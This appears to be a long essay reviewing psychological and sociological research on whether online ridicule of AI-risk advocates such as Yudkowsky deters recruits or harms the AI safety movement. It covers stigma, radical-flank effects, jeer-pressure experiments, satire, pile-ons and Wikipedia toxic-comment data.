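Newcomers have a further reason for caution, because people closely connected to a discredited person take on some of the discredit themselves. The sociologist Erving Goffman called this "courtesy stigma" in *Stigma* (1963). He reprints a letter to a newspaper advice column from a twelve-year-old girl whose father had been in prison. Her classmates' mothers had told them to keep away from her because her company would hurt their reputations. Goffman thought this spread of stigma gives people a reason to avoid such connections or end the ones they have.

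He also thought that the discredit weakens as it spreads. If so, jokes at Yudkowsky's expense should worry someone considering a job at MIRI more than someone who comes to AI safety through a university computer science course and has never read LessWrong. Recruitment should then suffer most in the organisations closest to Yudkowsky.

Goffman also distinguished between stigmas that everyone can see and those that people can hide. Fear of AI is easy to hide, which helps explain why it would be hard to observe ridicule driving people away. A doctoral student who expects her supervisor to laugh can choose another thesis topic, and nobody will record that the movement lost her.

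Goffman wrote that when a well-known member of a stigmatised group wins a prize or breaks a law, the other members receive a "slight transfer of credit or discredit". When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had warned about AI, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, a student with the same worry presumably became a little easier to take seriously. Discredit can spread the same way. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI condemned violence, and so did PauseAI, a separate group.

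Campaigns can condemn a threat more easily than they can decide what to do about a colleague whom people merely laugh at. The Swedish activists described constant pressure to disown the labelled groups. Most of them resisted, although the question split some organisations. If mockery of Yudkowsky works similarly, moderate researchers will probably feel they have to start by explaining that they aren't like him, and some of his allies will probably resent it.

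### Attack as a source of loyalty

The rejection-identification model, a well-known theory in psychology, gives reason for more optimism. In *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999) proposed that prejudice affects its targets in two opposing ways. Rejection by a powerful group hurts them, but people who expect that rejection also turn to their own group for acceptance, and a stronger attachment to that group makes them feel better.

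To test it, they surveyed 139 African Americans. Participants read about ten ambiguous situations, such as a waiter in a fancy restaurant taking their order last, and estimated how far racial prejudice was the cause. The average answer was 62%. People who saw more prejudice in their lives felt more attached to other African Americans, and that attachment went with higher wellbeing, but it made up for only part of the harm. With both effects included, someone one standard deviation higher in perceived prejudice scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on personal wellbeing. People who perceived more prejudice were also more hostile towards white people.

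The two effects can offset each other. In this study, simple correlations between perceived prejudice and self-esteem were close to zero, and the harm became clear only when the researchers estimated each effect separately. So if a survey found that AI-risk advocates who had seen a lot of mockery were about as happy as the rest, that wouldn't prove the mockery harmless, because it might have hurt them and also sent them to friends who comforted them. The researchers' model is open to doubt because participants answered everything at one time. Statistical checks favoured it over rival explanations, but a single questionnaire can't establish whether the prejudice people saw came before the attachment they felt or after it.

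A more obvious problem is that people can stop being AI-risk advocates but can't leave their race. Studies of people with body piercings are therefore a closer comparison. In *Rebels with a Cause*, Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues (2001) experimentally changed how much discrimination people with piercings perceived, and found that perceiving more made them identify more strongly with others who had piercings. Attack can therefore increase loyalty even to a group that people chose to join.

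Discrimination doesn't always unite a group. In *Rebels without a cause*, Jetten, Schmitt and Branscombe (2013) varied how common and how justified discrimination against people with piercings seemed. When participants with piercings thought it unjustified, they stayed fairly committed to the group whether it was common or rare. When they thought it justified, common discrimination made them identify less with the group, like a mistreated member less, and become more willing to take out their piercings to pass as ordinary.

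For AI safety, this suggests that the effect of a joke depends on whether members think it is fair. Members who believe the mockers haven't read the arguments should feel closer to the movement after a pile-on, while those who privately agree that Yudkowsky was foolish to accept $10,000 to debate an anonymous stranger may start to drift away. An accurate joke could therefore drive away more members than a crude one, although people may defend a belief about the end of the world more stubbornly than a body piercing.

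The effect of ridicule also depends on whether it targets a person or a group. Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues (2006) surveyed African immigrants and then women. In both surveys, people who reported more discrimination against themselves had lower self-esteem, but people who saw more discrimination against their group had higher self-esteem, perhaps because they felt less alone. A joke about "doomers" in general might therefore hurt an AI-risk advocate less than a joke that names them, and mockery of Yudkowsky may hurt him while bringing his readers together.

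A group that unites in response to ridicule may keep its members but become worse at listening to critics, including those inside it. In 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a member of the EA Forum described a week of growing distress over hostile Twitter posts. The member had hoped for a coalition with critics who focus on AI's present harms, but now suspected that if those critics kept refusing to cooperate, it was time to stop cooperating too. The member also suggested suing for defamation, which they called extreme. Although this is one person's tentative reaction, the shift from hoping for a coalition to considering retaliation resembles the hostility that Branscombe and colleagues measured.

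Attacks can also bring in outsiders, if they are shocking enough. Smithey and Kurtz collect cases in which governments beat or shot protesters and gained more opponents as a result. They expect overt violence to backfire most often, because it causes the most outrage. Jokes rarely outrage anyone who isn't their target, so AI safety shouldn't count on ridicule to bring in many recruits. Smithey and Kurtz also cite a review by Christian Davenport and Molly Inman, who found that studies of repression had reported every possible effect on protest, including none. Theory alone is therefore not enough to predict with confidence what mockery will do to a movement.

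### Extreme figures and moderate ones

Ridicule of a movement's most extreme figures might help everyone else in it. Researchers call the part of a movement with the most extreme tactics, demands or language its "radical flank", and they disagree about whether it makes moderates look reasonable by comparison or makes the whole movement look mad.

*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* divides AI safety advocates into radicals and moderates. Those it calls radicals, including PauseAI and MIRI, want burdensome restrictions on how anyone develops AI. Those it calls moderates look for less burdensome precautions that AI companies might accept. Some readers disliked the labels, and one complained that "radical" implies that these people exaggerate the danger.

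*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) provides the best evidence that a radical flank can help moderates. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change, people supported the same moderate group more when its movement also contained a radical one. The moderate group seemed less extreme next to the radicals, and participants identified with it more. If this happened in AI safety, a reader who had just laughed at Yudkowsky would be more willing to listen to a researcher who asks only for better testing.

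These experiments are hard to apply to Yudkowsky for two reasons. First, radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the effect, while a radical agenda did not. Yudkowsky's demands are extreme, but he pursues them mainly by writing and giving interviews. Second, participants read about two distinct groups, and moderates can benefit from the contrast only if the audience notices it. Many people who mock "doomers" don't make that distinction, and even careful critics such as Barnett and colleagues answered the movement by answering him.

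Other experiments show how a radical flank might harm a movement. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Willer in which conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that they had blocked a clinic's entrance, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who had caused a traffic jam. These results are consistent with the finding about moderates, because extreme conduct can reduce support for the people responsible and still make moderates look better. *The Radical Flank* (2024), by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two more experiments, which used invented newspaper articles about peaceful, violent and mixed protests. Support again depended on whether readers identified with the activists. None of these studies added mockery to the description of the radicals. Mockery might lead audiences to distinguish more sharply between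 radicals and moderates, or it might lead them to ridicule both.

For a radical flank to help, moderates would also have to use the hearing it gains them to ask for something more ambitious. One LessWrong commenter recalled hearing from people in AI governance that the pragmatists secretly favoured strong regulation, were grateful to those who made it easier to discuss, and would speak up when the time was right. The commenter suspected that this was wrong, or at least oversold.

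Mockery can also make more people aware of an idea. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that a proposed six-month pause in AI development was far too short, and the article came up at a White House press briefing. *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a post on the EA Forum, compares a clip of the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which hardly anyone in power will listen to astronomers who have found a comet on course for Earth. Some viewers must have first heard of Yudkowsky from the briefing. But he came up there because of his article, so the episode doesn't show that derision attracts attention that a serious argument wouldn't.

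### Whom a movement can afford to lose

A commenter replying to the distressed EA Forum member argued that even if ridicule does drive people away, the movement might not lose much. The commenter doubted that anyone was both susceptible to "sneer/dunk culture" and likely to be useful someday, and thought that people who want to improve the world and examine their own goals carefully would see through hostile pundits and find better writing. On this view, the movement could ignore the mockers and get on with its work.

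The commenter didn't extend this to every job, and specifically excluded work on public opinion. It is somewhat plausible for research, since a person who gives up on a technical problem because of a joke about Yudkowsky's clothes may not have been very interested in the problem. Similarly, Smithey and Kurtz cite a finding that political repression in Latin America filtered out the less committed challengers and left the more persistent ones.

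But the argument doesn't distinguish people who believe the joke, and conclude that AI risk is nonsense, from people who don't believe it but know that their employer or parents might. Careful thinking protects people from believing the joke themselves, but it doesn't change what their employer or parents believe. The Swedish activists who had grown cautious included people who had once been very militant. They were no less able than before, but they now had families and more to lose.

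Sensitivity to hostility may be unrelated to ability, in which case ridicule that deters a tenth of potential researchers would also deter about a tenth of the brilliant ones. People who are unmoved by mockery might also be unmoved by correct objections. Nobody appears to have tested any of this on people considering AI safety, so both the selection argument and this reply rest on guesses about who ridicule drives away.

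Whether ridicule harms the movement also depends on the movement's goals. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that a broader base may be the only way for AI safety to get what it wants. Ridicule is a bigger obstacle for a campaign seeking new laws than for a research group, which can manage with a few dozen unusually persistent people. The campaign needs voters who have never heard of LessWrong and would rather not join something their friends laugh at.

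### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how these effects could combine. Suppose that the attention ridicule attracts raises the number of potential joiners by a share *a*, and that the ridicule then deters a share *d* of them. The number who join changes by

(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) − 1.

The gain and the loss cancel out when *d* = *a*/(1 + *a*). If attention adds 25% to the pool, ridicule can deter 20% of the enlarged pool before numbers fall below where they started. If attention doubles the pool, ridicule can deter half.

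Ridicule might deter some people more than others. In an invented example, 100 people are considering joining, 70 in group A and 30 in group B, and ridicule deters 10% of group A but 40% of group B. Group B might be people with nervous employers, or people who already get more online abuse than most.

| Invented case | Group A | Group B | Total | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ridicule | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
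| Ridicule, no extra attention | 63 | 18 | 81 | 22% |
| Ridicule, and attention doubles both groups | 126 | 36 | 162 | 22% |
| Ridicule, and attention doubles A but triples B | 126 | 54 | 180 | 30% |

In the third case the movement has grown by 62%, and even group B has six more people than it would have had without ridicule. But group B's share has fallen from 30% to 22%, because ridicule filters out a larger fraction of group B while attention enlarges both pools by the same factor. A movement can therefore grow while becoming less inclusive. To restore the original balance, attention would have to multiply group B's pool by 1.5 times the factor for group A's, as in the last row, where B's pool triples and A's doubles.

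Growth alone is also little evidence of whether ridicule harms a movement. Suppose, in the same example, that alarming news about AI doubled the pool and the ridicule attracted nobody. The movement would still gain 162 members instead of 100, but it would have gained 200 without the ridicule.

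## Experiments on witnessing and using ridicule

If researchers randomly assign people to watch either ridicule or something harmless, and the two groups then behave differently, the ridicule is very probably the cause. Testimony and membership figures can't provide such strong evidence of cause. But none of the experiments described here used jokes about AI risk. Their targets include a clumsy bicycle instructor, people who believe in lizard men, the quarterback Tom Brady and a white supremacist, so applying the results to Yudkowsky and his readers takes some guesswork.

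### Watching someone else get mocked

The two experiments closest to the claim about newcomers were published in "Jeer Pressure" (2000), by the Canadian psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson. Janes and Olson suspected that people who watch someone get mocked worry about being next and start to act more cautiously. *Is It You or Is It Me?* (2010), also by Janes and Olson, describes both experiments and a later one.

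In the first experiment, each participant watched one of three eight-minute videos of a stand-up comedian. In one, he mocked another man, joking that the man had tried to join a lonely hearts club and was told that its members weren't that desperate. In another, he told the same jokes about himself. In the control video, the jokes had no human target; one was about crossing a hyena with a parrot. Because the first two videos used the same jokes, any difference between those groups had to come from whom the comedian mocked.

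Participants then rated how funny four cartoon strips were. The rating sheet already had scores on it, supposedly from earlier participants who were sharing paper to save trees. The researchers had invented these scores and reversed the order, so the funniest cartoons had the lowest scores. Participants whose ratings agreed with the sheet were probably conforming.

Janes and Olson measured fear of failure by having participants throw rope rings at a peg from a distance they chose. Earlier research had found that people who are afraid of failing tend to stand either very close, where they can hardly miss, or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing. People who are less afraid choose a moderate distance. Participants also thought of unusual uses for a brick, as a test of creativity.

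Participants who had watched the comedian mock another man kept closer to the false scores, and more of them stood very near the peg or very far from it. Those who had watched him mock himself behaved like the control group, so the harsh jokes made people cautious only when he aimed them at someone else. The groups did not differ on the brick task.

The second experiment replaced the comedian with a lesson on changing a bicycle tyre. The instructor kept making mistakes, and at one point pinched his finger in the pump. In one version he remarked, "I guess that's why they call it a foot pump!", in another his assistant said it, and in the control version nobody made fun of anyone. As in the first experiment, participants who had heard the assistant's jokes conformed more and chose more extreme distances in the ring toss, but there was no effect on creativity.

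This time Janes and Olson also tried to find out why. Participants decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Those who had heard the assistant mock the instructor recognised words such as "humiliated" and "mocked" faster than the others, which suggests that rejection was on their minds. When the researchers adjusted for this statistically, the difference in the ring toss disappeared but the difference in conformity remained. Fear of rejection may therefore explain why people avoided a fair test of their skill. Janes and Olson guess that the conformity came from a simpler wish not to stand out.

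These findings support the claim that ridicule affects people other than its target, but how much is unclear. In their 2010 account, Janes and Olson report which differences were statistically significant, but not the number of participants or the size of the differences. The only replication was by Janes and Olson themselves. In *Humor as an abrasive or a lubricant in social situations* (2015), they rely on the same two experiments for their evidence on conformity and fear of failure. Psychologists have failed to reproduce many well-known findings from that period, so an independent repetition with a large sample would be very useful.

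Janes and Olson think their videos probably understate the effect, because a recorded comedian can't turn on the viewer. A student who posts about AI risk could well be mocked too. They also expect ridicule to affect people more when they share the trait it mocks, as jokes about a bad athlete would bother an unathletic viewer more than a member of the college team. If so, jokes about Yudkowsky's lack of formal education would silence other self-taught people most. The experiments tested neither prediction, and the effect may also be weaker in real life, since people lose nothing by agreeing with a stranger about a cartoon, while someone who thinks that AI may kill their children has a strong motive to speak up.

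Which opinions people conform to would also depend on where they are. Janes and Olson's participants followed the only opinions they were shown. On X, the opinions around a mocked post come largely from the mockers. A nervous reader might agree with them or say nothing, and the movement could lose a recruit. On LessWrong, where most regulars take AI risk seriously, the same reader might go along with them and keep quiet about any doubts, which could deprive the movement of an internal critic.

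The later experiment used gentler jokes and tested only creativity. Participants watched one of three versions of a lesson in which a professor taught haiku. In one, he joked that his idea of roughing it was poor service at the Holiday Inn. In another, he made the same joke about somebody else, and in the third he made no jokes. Participants then turned printed circles into drawings. Those who had heard him mock himself produced more creative drawings than the other two groups, and they found him warmer and respected him more. Those who had heard him mock somebody else were no less creative than those who had heard no jokes.

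Mockery of other people did not reduce creativity in any of the three experiments, which is some evidence against the idea that it makes researchers less inventive. The poetry result also suggests that if advocates joked about the movement's odder habits in their talks, newcomers might be more willing to offer strange ideas. But this result has had less scrutiny than the others, since Janes and Olson's 2015 article still lists the study as an unpublished manuscript.

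Older experiments that Janes and Olson review show that ridicule can also change behaviour in ways its users intend. In a 1983 experiment, children watched puppets being corrected for bad behaviour. Six-year-olds avoided that behaviour more after seeing a puppet ridiculed than after hearing commands or suggestions. Four-year-olds did not, perhaps because they hadn't yet learned to recognise derision. In a 1981 experiment, university students received a course handout that either used cartoons to make fun of people who skipped the reading, insulted them without humour, or gently reminded everyone to do it. The students who got the cartoons did best on a surprise quiz.

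Students already know that they should do the reading, so the cartoons only had to make them feel a little ashamed, but a person who worries about AI may see nothing to be ashamed of. Ridicule would probably work best on people who are already somewhat embarrassed, as many newcomers could be.

### The target and the target's friends

An insult feels worse to its target when an audience laughs. In *When Is Humiliation More Intense?*, about a hundred participants imagined themselves in unpleasant situations in front of onlookers who either laughed or did not respond. Average humiliation was 4.38 with laughter and 3.69 without it, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Humiliation was higher with laughter in all three scenarios, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of them.

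Half a standard deviation is a fairly large effect in this kind of research, but participants were reporting how they expected to feel, minutes after reading a paragraph. People are often wrong about how they would react, and the experiment can't show whether a real target would still feel humiliated a week later. It does give some reason to treat a mocking public post differently from a private insult, because the target can see from the likes and reposts how many people are laughing.

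Friends of the target may react differently from strangers. *Vicarious Group-Based Rejection* describes experiments with Cyberball, a computer game in which some players stop throwing the ball to one of the others. Players who were left out felt humiliated, powerless and angry, but no more ashamed or afraid than anyone else. People who only watched a rival group exclude members of their own group also felt humiliated, powerless and angry.

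Shame and fear tend to stop people from acting, while anger often prompts them to act. Seeing Yudkowsky mocked may anger committed members of the movement and so make them more inclined to retaliate than to go quiet. Janes and Olson's participants, who had no tie to the man in the comedian's jokes, became cautious. Perhaps the same ridicule can anger insiders and silence outsiders. However, being left out of a ball game is different from being laughed at, and no experiment here compared insiders with outsiders.

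Some rudeness seems to have little emotional effect on onlookers. *Angry tweets* reports an experiment in which 297 young participants read either uncivil or intolerant posts by politicians. The intolerant posts had a significant effect on participants' negative emotions. The uncivil ones did not, though an experiment this small could have missed a modest effect. Researchers who draw this distinction generally use "uncivil" for bad manners and "intolerant" for attacks on people's rights or equal standing. Calling a forecast "inane" would be uncivil at most. Jibes about who is male or has an unusual household are closer to intolerance and may upset onlookers more.

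### Changing what people believe

The best evidence that ridicule can change beliefs comes from a Hungarian experiment by Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), reported in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*. They recruited 813 people from an internet panel chosen to resemble the national population. Everyone first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that Jews, bankers and the European Union secretly controlled or exploited the country. Participants rated their agreement with eight statements based on the speech, then heard one of four other recordings, each about three minutes long.

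One recording used facts and figures to rebut the theory and point out its logical flaws. A ridiculing version mocked the same flaws and portrayed believers as the sort of people who also believe in lizard men. An empathetic version appealed to sympathy for the groups the theory blamed, for example by comparing modern Jews to persecuted early Christians. A control group heard a weather forecast. Everyone then rated the eight statements again.

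| Recording | Fall in belief, in standard deviations | Difference from control group afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rational argument | 0.13 | 0.27 (*p* = 0.011) |
| Ridicule | 0.11 | 0.20 (*p* = 0.059) |
| Empathy | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the recordings had the same effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. When Orosz and colleagues compared ridicule with the weather forecast, the *p*-value was just above 0.05, but the fall within the ridicule group, about three points on a scale 80 points wide, was clearly significant. That fall is also the better measure of the effect of three minutes of mockery, because part of the gap between the groups existed before anyone heard a second recording.

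Ridicule worked a little, about as well as argument. This is some evidence in favor of mockery, but it has three limitations. The ridicule contained an argument, so it is unclear whether the jokes would have worked alone. Orosz and colleagues also excluded 104 people who hadn't listened to the recordings to the end. If mockery annoyed some believers enough to make them stop listening, the results would leave out people it had failed to persuade. Finally, the second questionnaire came right after the recording, before people could discuss it with friends who believed the theory.

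Conspiracy theories about Jews are also an imperfect stand-in for fear of AI, because few respected experts believe them. Someone who laughs at an AI forecast may later read that a Nobel laureate shares the concern.

People who have left conspiracy communities offer less support for mockery. *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'* (2025) concludes from former believers' accounts that laughing at a theory is ineffective, and suggests that rational arguments without personal attacks feel less threatening. The study wasn't an experiment, and people may misremember what changed their minds. But their accounts cover years of belief, while the Hungarian experiment covered about 15 minutes.

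Orosz and colleagues also write that people stopped joining the Ku Klux Klan within two weeks after the writer Stetson Kennedy exposed its secret handshakes and passwords in the 1940s. The story is unreliable evidence that ridicule can keep people from joining a movement. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, who had made it famous in *Freakonomics*, acknowledged in 2006 that Kennedy had misrepresented parts of his undercover work.

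Rudeness without much humour may push people further apart. Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The "Nasty Effect"*, using comments below a blog post about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. The participants, 2,338 Americans according to Scientific American, all read the same balanced post, followed by comments that made the same points either politely or with name-calling. The rude comments polarised readers' views of the technology's risks, depending on how religious they were and whether they already supported nanotechnology.

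Rude comments under an article about AI risk could polarise readers in the same way, making some dismiss the danger and others more worried than before. They might therefore create both supporters and opponents of the movement. But the effect may be weaker for AI, because Anderson and colleagues chose nanotechnology as a subject most people knew little about, and they thought familiarity might weaken the effect. Far more people now have opinions about AI than had opinions about nanotechnology in 2014.

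The result has also been hard to replicate. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020) repeated the experiment with 162 people at the University of Zurich, some of whom read about nanotechnology and others about nuclear power. Rude comments had no detectable effect on views of nanotechnology, and affected views of nuclear power only in combination with what readers already thought of it. With roughly 80 people for each technology, the study could easily have missed a small effect, so it weakens the original finding but does not refute it.

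Satire seems to harm a person's reputation more than straightforward criticism does. Hooria Jazaieri of Santa Clara University and Derek Rucker of Northwestern University studied whether humour softens or sharpens criticism. They analysed more than 100,000 YouTube comments and ran experiments with over 3,500 participants, ScienceBlog reports. In one experiment, 1,311 people watched real videos about celebrities, on topics such as Tom Brady's suspension over deflated footballs or Mark Zuckerberg's trouble over Facebook's sharing of personal data. Viewers considered the satirical and straightforward videos equally critical of their targets but formed a worse impression of the people in the satirical ones, according to the American Psychological Association's summary, reprinted by Caricatures Ireland.

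Jazaieri and Rucker think this is because satire makes its target seem less than fully human. In a further experiment, which The Psychologist describes, participants who had seen satire thought the target was less capable of acting with intention, thinking in complex ways and feeling emotion. This view was associated with a lower opinion of the target overall. Rucker told Kellogg Insight that satire "is actually worse than direct criticism for the target's reputation".

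These are the opinion experiments that most resemble what happens to Yudkowsky. The mock news story about his despair over potato salad is satire of a named person, while omnizoid's post about his errors is direct criticism. If the finding carries over, the story could leave readers with a worse impression of him than the post would, even though it is gentler and doesn't argue that he is wrong. But Jazaieri and Rucker mostly used famous people, and they say more research is needed on whether celebrities are more or less vulnerable to satire than other people. A worse impression of Yudkowsky also wouldn't necessarily make readers disbelieve in AI risk.

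Jokes about whole groups have had weaker effects on those who hear them. Janes and Olson describe experiments by Olson, Gregory Maio and Karen Hobden (1999) in which hearing disparaging jokes about men or lawyers did not change people's attitudes to those groups. But in an earlier experiment, people who recited jokes about Newfoundlanders, whom other Canadians sometimes stereotype as stupid, afterwards expressed more negative stereotypes than people who had recited other jokes. One explanation is that they inferred their own opinions from what they had just said.

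By analogy, a person who mocks "doomers" online may persuade themselves more than their readers. The analogy has limits, since men and lawyers, the targets of those jokes, have high status, and the researchers suspected that jokes might do more damage to a marginal group. In another experiment, sexist jokes made sexism seem more acceptable to men who were already hostile to women, but not to other men. Mockery of AI-risk advocates could similarly embolden people who already despise them without changing many other minds.

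### The cost to the mocker

Rudeness can damage a person's standing, even among their supporters. In *The Montagu principle*, Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka (2018) named their idea after M. W. Montagu's saying that civility costs nothing and buys everything. They contrasted it with the more cynical theory that politicians please their most partisan supporters by insulting the other side. Their studies followed politicians' approval over time and used real exchanges between Donald Trump and his adversaries. The University of Winnipeg, where Frimer works, reports that even Trump's most loyal supporters thought better of him when he answered a personal attack politely. In Pacific Standard's *Are Trump's Tweets Self-Defeating?*, Frimer and Skitka explain that rude politicians also did not gain by making their opponents look worse.

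A later project by Frimer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether rudeness gets people to listen. According to PsyPost, they compared the incivility of Trump's and Joe Biden's tweets with the number of followers each man gained the next day. They also showed 1,479 people civil or uncivil statements by politicians, and gave another 604 people speeches by fictional politicians. Participants were less interested in hearing more from the uncivil speakers. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Feinberg says rudeness may catch people's attention, but they find it morally distasteful.

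This suggests that mockery can hurt the mocker, which seems to conflict with Jazaieri and Rucker's finding that satire works. The difference may be humour. Janes and Olson suggest that ridicule can seem witty where an insult would look boorish, and that a target who objects to a joke risks looking like a poor sport. A good satirist might therefore avoid most of the disapproval that a rude politician faces. An anonymous account that calls Yudkowsky an idiot probably wouldn't, although it also has much less approval to lose than a president.

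Whether an attack hurts the attacker's reputation also depends on whether people notice the incivility. Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2026) tested this in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers know the results). Participants chose between fictional candidates who had attacked their opponents in various ways. How far they punished a candidate for an attack depended partly on how uncivil they thought it was. They saw more incivility in an attack when the surrounding campaign was already full of it. People with authoritarian or populist views, and those who felt socially marginalised, tended to see less. A post that looks vicious to a LessWrong regular may look like ordinary banter to the poster's followers, who would then have no reason to think less of the poster.

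Ridicule may also backfire when too many people join in. Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, then at Stanford, called this the "paradox of viral outrage" in 2018. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Outrage Can Backfire When It Goes Viral* reports that they ran six studies with more than 3,300 participants, beginning with one of 397 adults. Participants saw an offensive social media post, such as a racist or unpatriotic one, with angry replies underneath. *How viral outrage can backfire*, also from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people felt more sympathy for the person who wrote the post when ten users had replied than when only two had, even if that person was a white supremacist.

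According to Stanford News (2018), remarks that people admire individually can increase sympathy for the offender when there are many of them. People who join in may not notice this, because participants who had to write an angry reply themselves did not show the extra sympathy.

In further experiments, Sawaoka and Monin found that larger pile-ons made observers both more outraged at the offender and more sympathetic toward them (*Outraged but sympathetic*, 2020). The two reactions worked against each other, so adding more voices did little to strengthen the condemnation.

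AI-risk advocates might get more sympathy than a white supremacist because they have done much less to deserve an attack. But Sawaoka and Monin studied anger, and mass ridicule may look less like bullying than mass denunciation. Sympathizing with advocates is also very different from joining them. Someone can feel sorry for the target of a pile-on and decide on the same evidence never to risk one themselves, so the findings of the pile-on studies and the jeer-pressure experiments could both be right.

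### Where the results conflict

Whether these experiments favour ridicule depends on what the mocker is trying to do.

| Mocker's aim | Evidence that it works | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Make outsiders wary of joining in | Viewers conformed more and feared failure more (Janes and Olson) | Members of the target's own group may get angry instead (*Vicarious Group-Based Rejection*) |
| Change beliefs | Belief in a conspiracy theory fell slightly (Orosz and colleagues) | Argument did at least as well, and rude comments polarised readers (Anderson and colleagues) |
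| Lower the target's reputation | Satire did more damage than direct criticism (Jazaieri and Rucker) | Large pile-ons brought the target sympathy (Sawaoka and Monin) |
| Win approval | Little direct evidence, though humour may reduce the cost | Rude politicians lost approval (Frimer and Skitka) |

People on both sides can misread this evidence. A finding that ridicule works may please those who want to use it, but it also supports the claim that ridicule harms the AI safety movement. Satire that persuades readers that Yudkowsky is a fool hurts his cause. Only the results in the right-hand column are reassuring for the movement. A critic who defends mockery as effective can't consistently tell its targets that it makes no difference.

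The evidence that ridicule affects reputation seems stronger than the evidence that it affects belief, since Jazaieri and Rucker found a consistent result across several experiments, while the Hungarian effect was small and borderline by one measure. A single well-made joke about a person probably harms the movement's public image more than a pile-on does. A pile-on is likely to be worse for the target, however, if an audience's laughter adds to humiliation in real life as it did in the imagined scenarios.

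### What a laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas Yudkowsky's readers have seen people laugh at him since 2009. Repetition might wear them down, or they might get used to it, and an experiment with a single eight-minute video can't show which. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate the long-term harm, and years of mockery don't necessarily do many times the harm of one comedian.

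The participants also had little reason to care about the people they watched. Janes and Olson's viewers knew nothing about the mocked man except the jokes. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety may have friends in the movement who can explain that a joke is unfair, or a supervisor who made the joke, and may have read the forum for years before posting.

The most important limitation is that nobody in these experiments made a real decision to join anything. Standing closer to the peg in a ring toss has no consequences, and someone who is nervous in that game can still accept a job they care about. Salaries, visas and a partner's opinion could easily outweigh an effect that shows up clearly when people only have to judge how funny a cartoon is.

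A more direct test is possible. An organisation that runs a course on AI safety could assign people who enquire about it at random to one of two honest accounts of the field, one of which includes examples of the mockery that its members receive. It would then count how many in each group applied. The difficulty is the number of people required. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group who apply, the usual approximation for the size of each group is

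*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Suppose that 20% of people who enquire about a course normally apply. If mockery cut this to 15%, an experiment would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If mockery cut it to 18%, which is still a loss of one applicant in ten, the experiment would need about 6,000 in each group. It would also miss everyone whom earlier mockery had already kept from enquiring.

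## Activity records and surveys from other communities under online attack

Wikipedia's editors are unpaid and can leave whenever they like, so unlike participants in laboratory experiments, they make real decisions about whether to stay in a community. The site also dates their edits and their comments to each other, which lets researchers see whether people do less after an insult without asking them. Nobody has done this for AI safety, but it would be possible on a forum such as LessWrong, where posts and comments are also dated.

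### Wikipedia editors after a hostile comment

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments posted over 20 years on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors in the six most active language editions. People use an editor's talk page to write to that editor, so each comment had a clear recipient.

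The researchers found the hostile comments with Perspective, a program that newspapers such as The New York Times also use. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six measures, meaning about eight in ten people would call it toxic. This standard probably excludes most gentle teasing. Many comments that met it contained ethnic slurs.

Smirnov and colleagues then counted each recipient's active days, meaning days with at least one edit, in the 100 days before and after a toxic comment. Editors tend to be busiest around the time someone comments on their work, so some of them would have slowed down anyway. To allow for this, the researchers chose a comparison group of editors who had received only ordinary comments and had been about equally active. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

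Δ = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after ordinary − before ordinary).

| Edition | Change in active days over 100 days | Editors who received a toxic comment |
|---|---|---|
| English | −1.2 | 36,332 |
| German | −0.5 | 10,346 |
| French | −1.9 | 2,239 |
| Spanish | −0.6 | 2,446 |
| Italian | −0.3 | 3,567 |
| Russian | −1.2 | 1,134 |

All six losses were statistically significant. A score of 0.8 may mean different things in different languages, so the numbers don't show that French editors are more sensitive than Italian ones.

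The average loss of about one active day in 100 combines very different reactions. Among 50 randomly chosen editors who had each received exactly one toxic comment, some carried on as before, some paused and some never came back. Newcomers were especially vulnerable. Editors who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who didn't. Many newcomers leave even without an insult. On the English edition, 47% stop after a single edit, while the risk of leaving after the hundredth edit is only 0.7%. If AI safety forums work similarly, a sneer at someone's first post is much more likely to drive that person away than the same sneer at someone who has posted for years.

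The 2023 preprint was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, but the journal version changed "reduce" to "are associated with". The more cautious wording is right, because the editors who received toxic comments were matched with the comparison group only on how active they had been. A bitter argument over an article could both provoke an insult and drive an editor away, so the editor might have left even without the insult. Someone who vandalises pages for fun may also attract abuse, then stop editing because they get bored or lose their account.

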